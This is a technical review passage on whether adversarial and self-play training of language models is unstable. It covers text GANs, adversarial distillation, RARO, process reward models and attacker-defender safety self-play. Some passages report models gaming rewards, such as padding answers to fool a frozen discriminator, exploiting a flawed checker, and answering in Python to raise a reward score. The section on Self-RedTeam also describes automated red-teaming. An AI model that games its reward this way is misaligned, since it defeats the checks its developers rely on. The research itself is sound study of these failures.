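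SeqGAN's stability depended on the update schedule. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator had enough updates to keep up.

The oracle test on which SeqGAN appeared to beat ordinary training did not measure diversity, so a model could do well by writing the same likely sequence every time. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this mattered by changing the temperature of an ordinarily trained model. Temperature divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, so lowering it makes the highest-scoring tokens more probable. At a temperature of 1, the model scored 9.40 on the oracle test, worse than SeqGAN. At 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than every GAN in the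 comparison, with no further training.

Caccia and colleagues then compared models' quality and diversity across a range of temperatures. They built a GAN that combined the best ideas from earlier ones and tried 300 configurations of it, but only a sixth as many of the ordinary model. The ordinary model still gave better quality at every level of diversity, on both the artificial data and news text.

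One comparison on the news text used BLEU-5, which measures overlap in phrases of up to five words. More overlap with real text indicates higher quality, and more overlap among a model's own sentences indicates more repetition. The ordinary model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 for quality and 0.41 for repetition. LeakGAN, a leading text GAN, was worse on both, at 0.27 and 0.51.

These GANs all started from ordinary training. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes ScratchGAN, which was trained without it. A discriminator that judged only complete sentences could easily reject all the early attempts, leaving the generator nothing to learn from. ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scored the text after every token. The team also used large batches to average out noise in the gradient and regularised the discriminator with dropout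 and weight decay.

ScratchGAN learned to generate text starting from random weights, which earlier GANs had barely managed. On Wikipedia articles, it beat an ordinary LSTM on a measure similar to FID that compares sentence embeddings. But on news text its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the LSTM and 5,725 for a random model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a perplexity of 42 corresponds to choosing among 42 equally likely words. Ordinary training minimises perplexity directly, so the comparison favours the LSTM, but the gap is large.

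The paper on ELECTRA, the text encoder discussed earlier, also describes using reinforcement learning to train the generator to fool the discriminator. This generator was worse at predicting hidden words than one trained the ordinary way, and it put most of its probability on a single token. The final version of ELECTRA uses a generator trained the ordinary way.

### What defeated text GANs?

Cycling between the generator and discriminator is the least supported explanation, because none of these experiments tested for it. SeqGAN's sensitivity to the update schedule shows that the balance between the two networks matters, but a discriminator that lags behind the generator can give bad rewards without any cycling.

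Gradient variance was an obstacle. ScratchGAN's large batches were meant to reduce it, and the team found them essential, along with frequent rewards and a regularised discriminator. ELECTRA's result also fits this explanation, since reinforcement learning is inefficient when there are many words to choose from. But variance can't be the only problem, because Caccia and colleagues also tested FM-GAN, which uses a differentiable loss instead of policy gradients, and it still performed worse than ordinary training.

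There is good evidence that GANs lose diversity when trained on text. Caccia and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and most of the official GAN code they tried was prone to extreme mode collapse. ELECTRA's generator had a similar problem. However, the changing discriminator may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning can also destroy entropy when the reward is fixed. Lost diversity also doesn't fully explain why GANs did worse than ordinary language models. Lowering an ordinary model's temperature reduces diversity too, but it produced better text than the GANs at the same level of diversity.

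The strength of ordinary training is the best-supported explanation for why text GANs lost. The best GANs in the 300-configuration search used the smallest learning rate and a lot of ordinary pretraining, so they did best when the adversarial stage changed them little. There is also a mathematical reason to expect ordinary training to be hard to beat. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of text. As de Masson d'Autume and colleagues note, using $p^*(y)/p_\theta(y)$ as the reward turns the policy gradient into the ordinary one:

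$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{p^*(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)]$$

A perfect discriminator would supply this ratio, since its output would satisfy $D/(1-D) = p^*/p_\theta$. Even then, this reward would give the generator the same average gradient as ordinary training. The GAN would have to estimate that gradient from its own samples, while ordinary training can calculate it directly from real text. Other rewards give different gradients and could in principle produce better text, but the text GANs in these comparisons didn't.

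All of this evidence comes from small models. SeqGAN and ScratchGAN used LSTMs. SeqGAN's oracle had only 32 hidden units, and ScratchGAN's news experiments used a vocabulary of 5,700 words. ELECTRA's experiment used a BERT-sized encoder. None of these experiments tested a text generator with a billion parameters.

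## Is a language model unstable when trained against a discriminator that learns alongside it?

Language models trained against a discriminator that learns alongside them have usually been stable in the runs published so far, which go up to 14 billion parameters. In the most direct comparison, training failed with a frozen discriminator but stayed stable with a learning one. However, all of these systems use extra measures to keep the model and discriminator in balance, and a 1.5-billion-parameter run oscillated severely and then collapsed when researchers removed one of those measures.

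Unlike the early text GANs, these systems also start with a pretrained generator that already writes fluent answers, so adversarial training only has to improve them.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, developers can usually see its text but not the probabilities behind it. They normally fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers with average-loss training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a discriminator and called the method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

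The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output layer that gives each answer a single score $D$. For a prompt $x$, a teacher's answer $y_t$ and a student's answer $G(x)$, the objective is

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(G(x))\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the teacher's answer above the student's. The loss is 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores two points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the student's answer scores two points higher.

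Since the gradient can't pass through the student's tokens, the student learns by reinforcement learning, with $D(G(x))$ as the reward. The algorithm is GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Here the student writes eight, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

On each batch, the student generates answers, and an update makes those with a positive advantage more likely. A second update then trains the discriminator to separate the same student answers from the teacher's. A weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) keeps the student near its starting point.

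The student and the discriminator each warm up for one epoch (one pass through the data) before two epochs of adversarial training. During the warmup, the student fine-tunes on about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's.

To measure quality, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer against a reference answer of its own, so that 50 means the two were equally good. These are the scores on held-out prompts from real chatbot users, where the teacher scored 51.7:

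| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuning only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Warming up both the student and the discriminator improved results. The 7B student scored 50.8 with both warm-ups, 49.7 without its own, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly below fine-tuning alone. Ye and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two models. Without warm-up, the student is too easy to tell from the teacher, and the discriminator gives feedback too poor to learn from. Pairing the 3B student with a stronger 7B discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

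These results show that GAD is sensitive to its set-up, but quality losses of about one or two points aren't signs of oscillation or divergence. The paper also reports no repeat runs, so a one-point gap could be partly due to chance.

### Freezing the discriminator

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned the student for one epoch, trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs, and then held the discriminator fixed as the reward. Within about 300 updates the student had learned to exploit it, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens when the teacher averaged about 330. With a discriminator that kept learning, they saw no such exploitation over "thousands of training steps", though a third of the run's roughly 2,400 steps were warm-up, leaving about 1,600 steps of adversarial training.

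The difference arises because the frozen discriminator was trained only on answers from the fine-tuned student, so nothing in its training determined the right score for a very long answer. If long answers happen to score well, the student writes longer ones, and the reward is never corrected. A discriminator that is still learning receives these long answers in its next batch, alongside shorter ones from the teacher, and learns to identify the student's answers by their length.

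The correction may be incomplete. The 14B student's answers averaged 322 tokens before distillation, 319 after fine-tuning alone, and 439 after GAD. Language model judges often prefer longer answers, so length may account for some of GAD's gain. But human raters also chose GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

### The moving target

A discriminator that learns only from the student's latest answers has a target that keeps moving. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the best score it could give an answer $y$ to a particular prompt:

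$$r^*(y) = \log \frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution of answers, $q$ is the distribution of student answers in the discriminator's training data, and $c$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. In GAD, $q$ is the current student, so each student update changes the correct scores. If the student stops making some mistake, the discriminator no longer trains on it, and may no longer penalise it when the student makes it again.

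Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch from a pool of recent comparisons. They kept the batch size the same, and the student still trained only on fresh answers.

Their worked example has two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the current student gives it 20% of the time. With fresh answers only, the best discriminator scores A above B by

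$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

Now suppose that recent versions of the student gave A half the time. Mixing old and new answers equally makes $q$ equal to 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and the gap falls to

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} \approx 2.01$$

The discriminator still prefers A but reacts less to one snapshot of the student.

Under GRPO, however, this change would not affect the student, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap when there are only two possible scores. If two of the eight answers are A, each A gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. As Ma and colleagues point out, the pool affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, which it can do when there are more than two kinds of answer.

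The pool can also make the student overshoot the teacher's mix of answers. Suppose the student already matches that mix, which is 80% A and 20% B. Fresh answers alone correctly give a gap of zero, but adding the old half-and-half answers gives a gap of 0.77, so the student would keep moving towards A. Ma and colleagues kept the pool small, at 4,096 comparisons or about 16 updates' worth. A small pool limits this bias, but mistakes also drop out of it soon after the student stops making them.

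The tests used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three pairs of runs for each. The GAD run and the pooled run in each pair used the same warm-up checkpoint and data order. The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. The pooled runs scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these combinations share prompts and so aren't independent.

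For one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator could pick out the teacher's answer when the student's was fresh:

| | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Dips below chance, out of 748 updates | 6 | 1 |

During a dip, the discriminator scores the student's answers as more teacher-like than the teacher's own. Six dips in 748 updates is mild instability, and the discriminator evidently recovered from them. Each student generated its own answers, so the smoother curve may be partly due to differences between the students rather than a steadier discriminator.

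The averages also show that the game was far from equilibrium. The discriminator was still right about 90% of the time, whereas it would be right only 50% of the time if the student had matched the teacher. Results about rotation close to an equilibrium may therefore have little bearing on runs like these, which stop long before reaching one.

### Scores too close to compare

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran GAD with a 3B student and found a different weakness. The discriminator is trained to separate the teacher's answer from the student's, but GRPO learns only from differences between the scores of the student's own answers. The discriminator's loss does nothing to preserve those differences.

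For a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers average 0. The average loss is 0.13 if both student answers score 0, and 0.18 if they score −1 and 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the student's scores, so when those scores are nearly equal, it turns small errors in them into full-sized advantages.

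Cui and colleagues counted a group of answers as nearly flat if the spread of its rewards was below 15% of the overall spread at that step. About 8.5% of GAD's groups were nearly flat, which wastes some of the training signal, but the share stayed almost the same through the early, middle and late parts of a 1,500-step run. A fix that included an extra loss term to pull each group's scores towards an even spread cut the share to below 2%.

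### RARO, with one model in both roles

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, provide the clearest case of instability. Their system, RARO, teaches a model to reason from expert answers alone, for tasks where no program can check the result. A single language model plays both roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees the expert's answer and the policy's side by side, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. These are the rewards on mathematics problems:

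| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic gets a higher expected reward from declaring a tie than from guessing whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without this option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be random. Declaring a tie gives the policy a steady reward of 0.6 instead.

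The tie option can also make training fail. The two rewards add up to 1 when the critic makes a choice but to 1.15 when it declares a tie, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. A critic that always declares a tie is guaranteed a reward of 0.55. The policy then gets 0.6 for every answer, good or bad, so the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

The replay buffer guards against forgetting. Half of the critic's comparisons use the policy's current answers, and the other half use answers from a store of everything the policy has produced since the start of training. Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 updates.

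Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 1.5B model training on mathematics:

| Component removed | Test accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | Ties settled at about 70% of verdicts |
| Shared model (separate policy and critic instead) | 39.4% | Lower final accuracy |
| Tie option | 38.6% | Lower final accuracy |
| Side-by-side comparison | 36.9% | The policy's reward became much noisier |
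| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| Replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward oscillated severely after about 300 steps, then it defaulted to ties |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers reached 35.7% accuracy, so adversarial training without the replay buffer did no better. The error on each accuracy is about 1.9 points, estimated by resampling the test questions rather than repeating the training, so the smaller differences could be chance. The switch to constant ties is harder to attribute to chance because it is visible in the training curves.

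The reward table probably explains why two different failures ended in constant ties. Once the critic's accuracy falls below 55%, it gets more reward by always declaring a tie than by choosing an answer. The critic couldn't tell the answers apart without reasoning, and Cai and colleagues found that without the buffer, the policy kept cycling back to old tricks after the critic had forgotten them.

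This is the closest a language model run has come to the cycling that theory predicts for two-player games. But the evidence is only an oscillating reward, without a measurement of how the parameters moved. Forgetting could make the reward oscillate without the rotation seen in the game $xy$, and the success of the buffer suggests that it did.

With every component in place, training was steady on mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, but less steady on poetry. In the 7B poetry run, both roles' rewards oscillated, as did the validation score, though it rose overall. With GPT-5 as the judge, the final model's poems still beat the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative method at that size.

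On Countdown, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% at 1.5B to 49.7% at 3B, and the larger model got worse as training went on. The critic was not the cause, because accuracy also fell from 1.5B to 3B, from 57.7% to 53.5%, when Cai and colleagues replaced it with a program that checks each answer correctly. They suspect a mismatch between the software used for generation and the software used for training, the same problem that appeared in *Ring-Zero*.

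### Adversarial process reward models

The discriminator can also be the model that developers want to keep. A process reward model judges whether each step of a solution is correct. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one against a generator that rewrites correct steps to introduce subtle errors. Both were eight-billion-parameter Llama models. The generator earned a point when the reward model missed an error and lost one when the rewritten step was still correct.

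Training used many stabilisers. The generator and the reward model each took five updates while the other stayed frozen. Both had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and both used the optimistic updates that theory recommends to counter rotation. Half of the steps used to train the reward model were correct, and the other half came from current and past versions of the generator.

Juneja and colleagues tested two of these measures by having the reward model guide a separate 20-billion-parameter model through mathematics problems. That model's accuracy was 85.2% with all the measures in place, 80.9% without the entropy bonus, 79.2% without optimistic updates and 78.4% without either. They attribute the drops to instability but show no training curves or repeat runs, so the reward model may have oscillated or just learned less.

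The paper also offers a proof that training converges, but the proof has a gap. It relies on the penalties giving each player's objective enough curvature to guarantee convergence. That works in a zero-sum game, where the interaction between the players cancels, but this game isn't zero-sum. For example, let one player choose $x$ to maximise $2xy - x^2/2$ while the other chooses $y$ to maximise $2xy - y^2/2$. Each objective has a single peak for its own player, but the best $x$ is always $2y$ and the best $y$ is always $2x$, so $x$ and $y$ grow without limit as the players respond to each other. Juneja and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

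### Is the moving opponent a risk or a safeguard?

These results may mean that co-training works only with several stabilisers. RARO is the strongest evidence for this, since learning stopped when either the buffer or the critic's reasoning was removed. But some of the stabilisers aren't there because of the opponent. The KL penalty is standard in reinforcement learning, and warm-up can help when only one model is learning. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a fixed teacher scores the student's answers. In one setting, with the Qwen3-4B model, the answers the teacher favoured most tended to be the worse ones, and training collapsed. Starting from a warmed-up model avoided the collapse.

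Only the measures that preserve old answers and keep the critic's verdicts informative seem specific to training against an opponent that learns. Even these aren't always essential, because GAD ran for about 1,600 adversarial steps, with students of up to 14B parameters, without storing old answers. GAD may need them less because its student has already trained on the teacher's answers when adversarial training begins, whereas RARO starts from a general-purpose chat model, though neither paper tests this explanation.

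Another reading is that a discriminator that keeps learning is safer to train against than a fixed reward. GAD's result with a frozen discriminator is evidence for this, as is an experiment in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) on a version of Countdown with a deliberately flawed checker. Training on the checker alone collapsed into exploiting the flaw. Multiplying the checker's verdict by the output of a discriminator that was learning to recognise the demonstration answers raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with little exploitation. However, the discriminator also added new information, so the experiment doesn't show that its continued learning caused the improvement.

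A fixed reward can outperform a learning discriminator when the reward is correct. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the 7B model reached 66.2% on mathematics with a correct checker, against 57.5% with RARO. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a learning discriminator is safer than a fixed reward with flaws the model can find.

A fixed comparison can also be safe if the student doesn't search for high scores while it trains. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the student's original answers once and trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. They describe GAD as fragile, mainly citing the general difficulties of adversarial training. Ma and colleagues' six GAD runs and Cui and colleagues' 1,500-step run don't support this, since neither team reports a collapse.

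All of these results could make training look steadier than it is. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the best GPT-4o score among those whose answers were an acceptable length. Cai and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best validation result. Both methods can find a good model in a run whose performance fluctuates or later declines, just as the best BigGAN models came from runs that later collapsed. Only Ma and colleagues repeated their runs with different seeds, and their stability figures come from a single pair.

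Failed settings may also have gone unreported. Ye and colleagues searched learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but they ran GAD's adversarial stage at $10^{-6}$ in every experiment. They don't report whether higher rates made GAD unstable or only lowered its scores, so it is unclear how close the successful runs were to instability.

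## Is zero-sum play between language models unstable?

Zero-sum play between language models can fail badly, but the published failures have more to do with noisy or wrong rewards than with the competition. In the clearest case, a model playing simple games against itself stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps, and reducing noise alone prevented this. No published run appears to show the cycling that theory predicts for two-player games.

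In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards add up to zero. In self-play, a single language model usually plays both roles, which share weights and differ only in their prompts.

Sharing weights may seem to guarantee a conflict, but opposite rewards don't always produce opposite gradients. Let $f(a, b)$ be the first player's expected reward when the first player has parameters $a$ and the second has parameters $b$. If the roles are interchangeable, $f(a, b) = -f(b, a)$. With shared weights, $a = b = \theta$, and differentiating gives

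$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}$$

The left side is the direction that helps the first player, and the right side is the direction that helps the second. They are equal, so both roles push the weights in the same direction. Most real games aren't fully symmetric, so some conflict can remain. For example, moving first helps in tic-tac-toe, and an attacker's job differs from a defender's.

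### SPIRAL and the loss of reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game about trading resources. The models had four to eight billion parameters and came mainly from the Qwen and Llama families. Training lasted 400 steps and used no KL penalty. Each model reasoned in writing before each move and, when the game ended, received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

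The team used a policy gradient with a separate baseline for each role in each game. The baseline $b$ is a running average of that role's past rewards, and training uses $R - b$ in place of the reward $R$. Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.6. A win then counts as 0.4 for the first player but 1.6 for the second, who usually loses. A single baseline for both roles would have no effect, because the two players' rewards always average to zero.

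Removing the separate baselines had a large effect:

| | With separate baselines | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length of responses | Stable at 1,300–1,500 characters | Fell from about 2,000 to almost zero |
| General reasoning score | Rose from 40% to 47% | Fell from 44% to 40% |
| Size of the gradient | Steady at about 0.1 | Spiked, then fell to almost zero |

Without the baselines, the model ended up writing little more than its move. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. The paper is inconsistent about when the model lost its reasoning, with timings that range from within 100 steps to after 200.

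Reward noise is the best explanation for this collapse. The players' goals were equally opposed in both runs, but only one collapsed. A baseline that doesn't depend on the model's current moves leaves the average policy gradient unchanged and only reduces the noise in individual estimates. In the 80–20 example, the baseline cuts the average squared reward from 1 to 0.64. It would make no difference in an evenly balanced game, so its benefit depends on how lopsided the games are.

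With the baselines in place, self-play raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model reached 39.7%.

Liu and colleagues also tried fixed opponents. Training against random moves collapsed. Training against either of two fixed language models worked at first and then levelled off, with smaller benchmark gains than self-play. The win rates were:

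| Training step | Trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, playing Gemini | Self-play, playing its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The team interprets the rise against Gemini as the player learning to exploit a fixed opponent. A player that was simply improving would show the same rise, so the smaller benchmark gains are better evidence that players learn less from fixed opponents.

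### Many games instead of three

SPIRAL's baselines become unreliable when there are too many games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games and expanded them into 336 variants. A training run visits each variant too few times for a good running average.

Their alternative, CRAB, estimates a role's expected reward by combining results from the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. It also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's current position is. These are the average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

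| Model | Before self-play | SPIRAL's baselines | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

The table reports only selected checkpoints, which hides much of the instability. With SPIRAL's baselines, the 4B model peaked early, fell below its starting score by step 40 and recovered only near the end of the 200 steps. With CRAB, it stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint tested. Neither method changes the game or the average gradient, so the difference again points to noise as the cause of the instability. Each setting had only one run, but CRAB also did better on all four models when the team played each variant once per step instead of five times.

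A different problem with the three original games is that good players often draw. Over 200 steps, draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31%, depending on the model. A draw gives both players zero, so if every available move leads to a draw, the model has nothing more to learn from the game. This stalls training but doesn't make it unstable. On the larger set of games, draws stayed between 3% and 15%.

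### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, an attacker rewrites a request to get a bad answer, and a defender tries to respond well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system called Self-RedTeam in which one model plays both roles. The ideal objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid p)}\,[r(p, y)]$$

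where $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ the defender, $p$ the attacker's prompt, $y$ the defender's answer and $r$ a safety score from −1 to 1. The team proved that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by the scorer. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would do better by refusing, which scores zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium.

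In practice, only part of the reward is zero-sum. That part depends on whether the answer is harmful and whether the defender correctly decides to answer or refuse. Half of the starting requests are harmless, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. Both players also earn a reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the original request's intent. Training also uses a KL penalty and normalises each role's advantages separately, which the team found critical. The separate normalisation is similar to the separate baselines in SPIRAL.

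In the training curves, averaged over three runs, the defender starts out weak and improves steadily while attacks succeed less often. The curves don't suggest a collapse, though averaging could hide cycles that peak at different times in different runs. Attacks became repetitive when the team trained the attacker against a frozen defender, with a single tactic making up 86% of them. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. This agrees with Tava's finding that attacks lost more diversity against a frozen defender.

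Self-play did harm the 14-billion-parameter model's conversation, but so did training without a learning attacker:

| Training | Successful attacks on a hard test set | Conversation win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary fine-tuning | 37.2% | 38.1% |

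Conversational quality probably fell because the safety game doesn't directly reward it. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers restored it but made the model somewhat less safe. The private reasoning format may also have contributed, because self-play without it kept a win rate of 37.7%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a strictly zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish. The paper instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects harmless ones. It also uses separate models for attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses separate models, and updates each one while the other stays frozen.

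The order of play is another reason to expect less circling in safety games than in $xy$. The defender sees the prompt before answering, so its best answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. If the defender had separate parameters for each prompt, its target would be fixed, so it could settle and the attacker could then adapt to it. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so training on new attacks can still make it worse at handling old ones.

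### Language Self-Play and the KL penalty

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a three-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions as a "Challenger" and answer them as a "Solver". A reward model scored the answers. The Solver was trained to raise the score, and the Challenger was trained to lower the Solver's average score on each instruction.

The Challenger could win by writing meaningless text that no one can answer well. Kuba and colleagues call the KL penalty "pivotal" because it keeps the Challenger close to the original model, which rarely writes such text. The penalty therefore helps keep the game useful as well as limiting how far the weights move.

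The penalty didn't always prevent failure. In some experiments, play degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The reward was at fault in the Python case, because the Solver was raising a score that didn't measure helpfulness. The team fixed the problem by having the original model rate the quality of each exchange and adding this rating to both players' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

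The strictly zero-sum version also worked with a different reward model. It won 40.1% of comparisons with the original model, while the version with quality ratings won 40.6% and ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Kuba and colleagues chose self-play partly because training a separate adversary is "notoriously unstable", but the two papers they cite for this are about GANs.

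### When a model writes its own problems

In a proposer-solver system, one role writes problems and the other solves them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 4B for both roles. The proposer writes a short Python program, and the solver predicts its output. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's accuracy.

This game isn't strictly zero-sum, because the solver also trains on older problems and the two roles can use different definitions of a correct answer. In some versions, the solver's reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree with each other, whether or not they are right. The proposer's answer key is either the program's real output or the proposer's own claim about it.

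The main experiment tested a filter that runs each program twice and accepts it only if it works and gives the same output both times. The team repeated the experiment in a toy language where a valid program always has a single definite output. These are the solver's accuracies after training:

| Answer key for the proposer | Solver's reward | Python, with filter | Python, no filter | Toy language, with filter | Toy language, no filter |
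|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correctness | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Proposer's claim | Correctness | Not tested | 0.6% | Not tested | 58% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language. Every Python run without the filter collapsed, despite a KL penalty.

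Both routes to collapse involve a wrong reward. When solvers are rewarded for agreement, 16 identical wrong answers all get the full reward, so their advantages are zero and nothing corrects the mistake. When solvers are rewarded for correctness, collapse comes from programs whose output varies between runs, which makes the reference answers arbitrary. The toy language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded for correctness in it stayed near their starting accuracy.

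Competition between the proposer and the solver may contribute to collapse, since the proposer gets the most reward for problems the solver can't answer. But the filter prevented collapse without removing the competition, so opposed goals weren't enough to cause it.

The collapse can also begin before test scores fall. With the agreement reward, letting through 5% of the programs that failed the check widened the gap between reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy stayed at about 67%. When 40% were let through, test accuracy fell to 0.4%.

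In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that entropy fell gradually in a similar system with models of three and seven billion parameters. In the smaller model, entropy fell more slowly when they stopped updating the proposer role. This is some evidence that a second learning role makes entropy fall faster, but they suggest that the cause is just the extra updates to the shared model. Rewarding the proposer for problems solved half the time, instead of for harder ones, had little effect on entropy and reduced accuracy by 2%.

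### Preferences as a two-player game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually gives each answer a single score. This assumes that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that real preferences may contain cycles. Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose equal numbers of raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

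*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turns this into a game in which two models each write an answer and a preference model picks the winner. The goal is a model that wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example, the solution gives each answer a third of the time.

Simple self-play circles this solution. Suppose the model gives the answers with probabilities $\pi_A$, $\pi_B$ and $\pi_C$, and training raises each answer's raw score in proportion to how often it wins. With very small steps,

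$$\dot\pi_A = \tfrac{1}{6}\pi_A(\pi_B - \pi_C), \quad \dot\pi_B = \tfrac{1}{6}\pi_B(\pi_C - \pi_A), \quad \dot\pi_C = \tfrac{1}{6}\pi_C(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

where the dot means the rate of change. When A is common, C grows because it beats A. Then B grows because it beats C, and A returns because it beats B. The product $\pi_A \pi_B \pi_C$ never changes, so the model keeps circling. With larger steps the product shrinks and the model spirals outwards, much as simultaneous updates do in the game $xy$. The symmetry between the players doesn't prevent this, even though both roles push the shared weights in the same direction.

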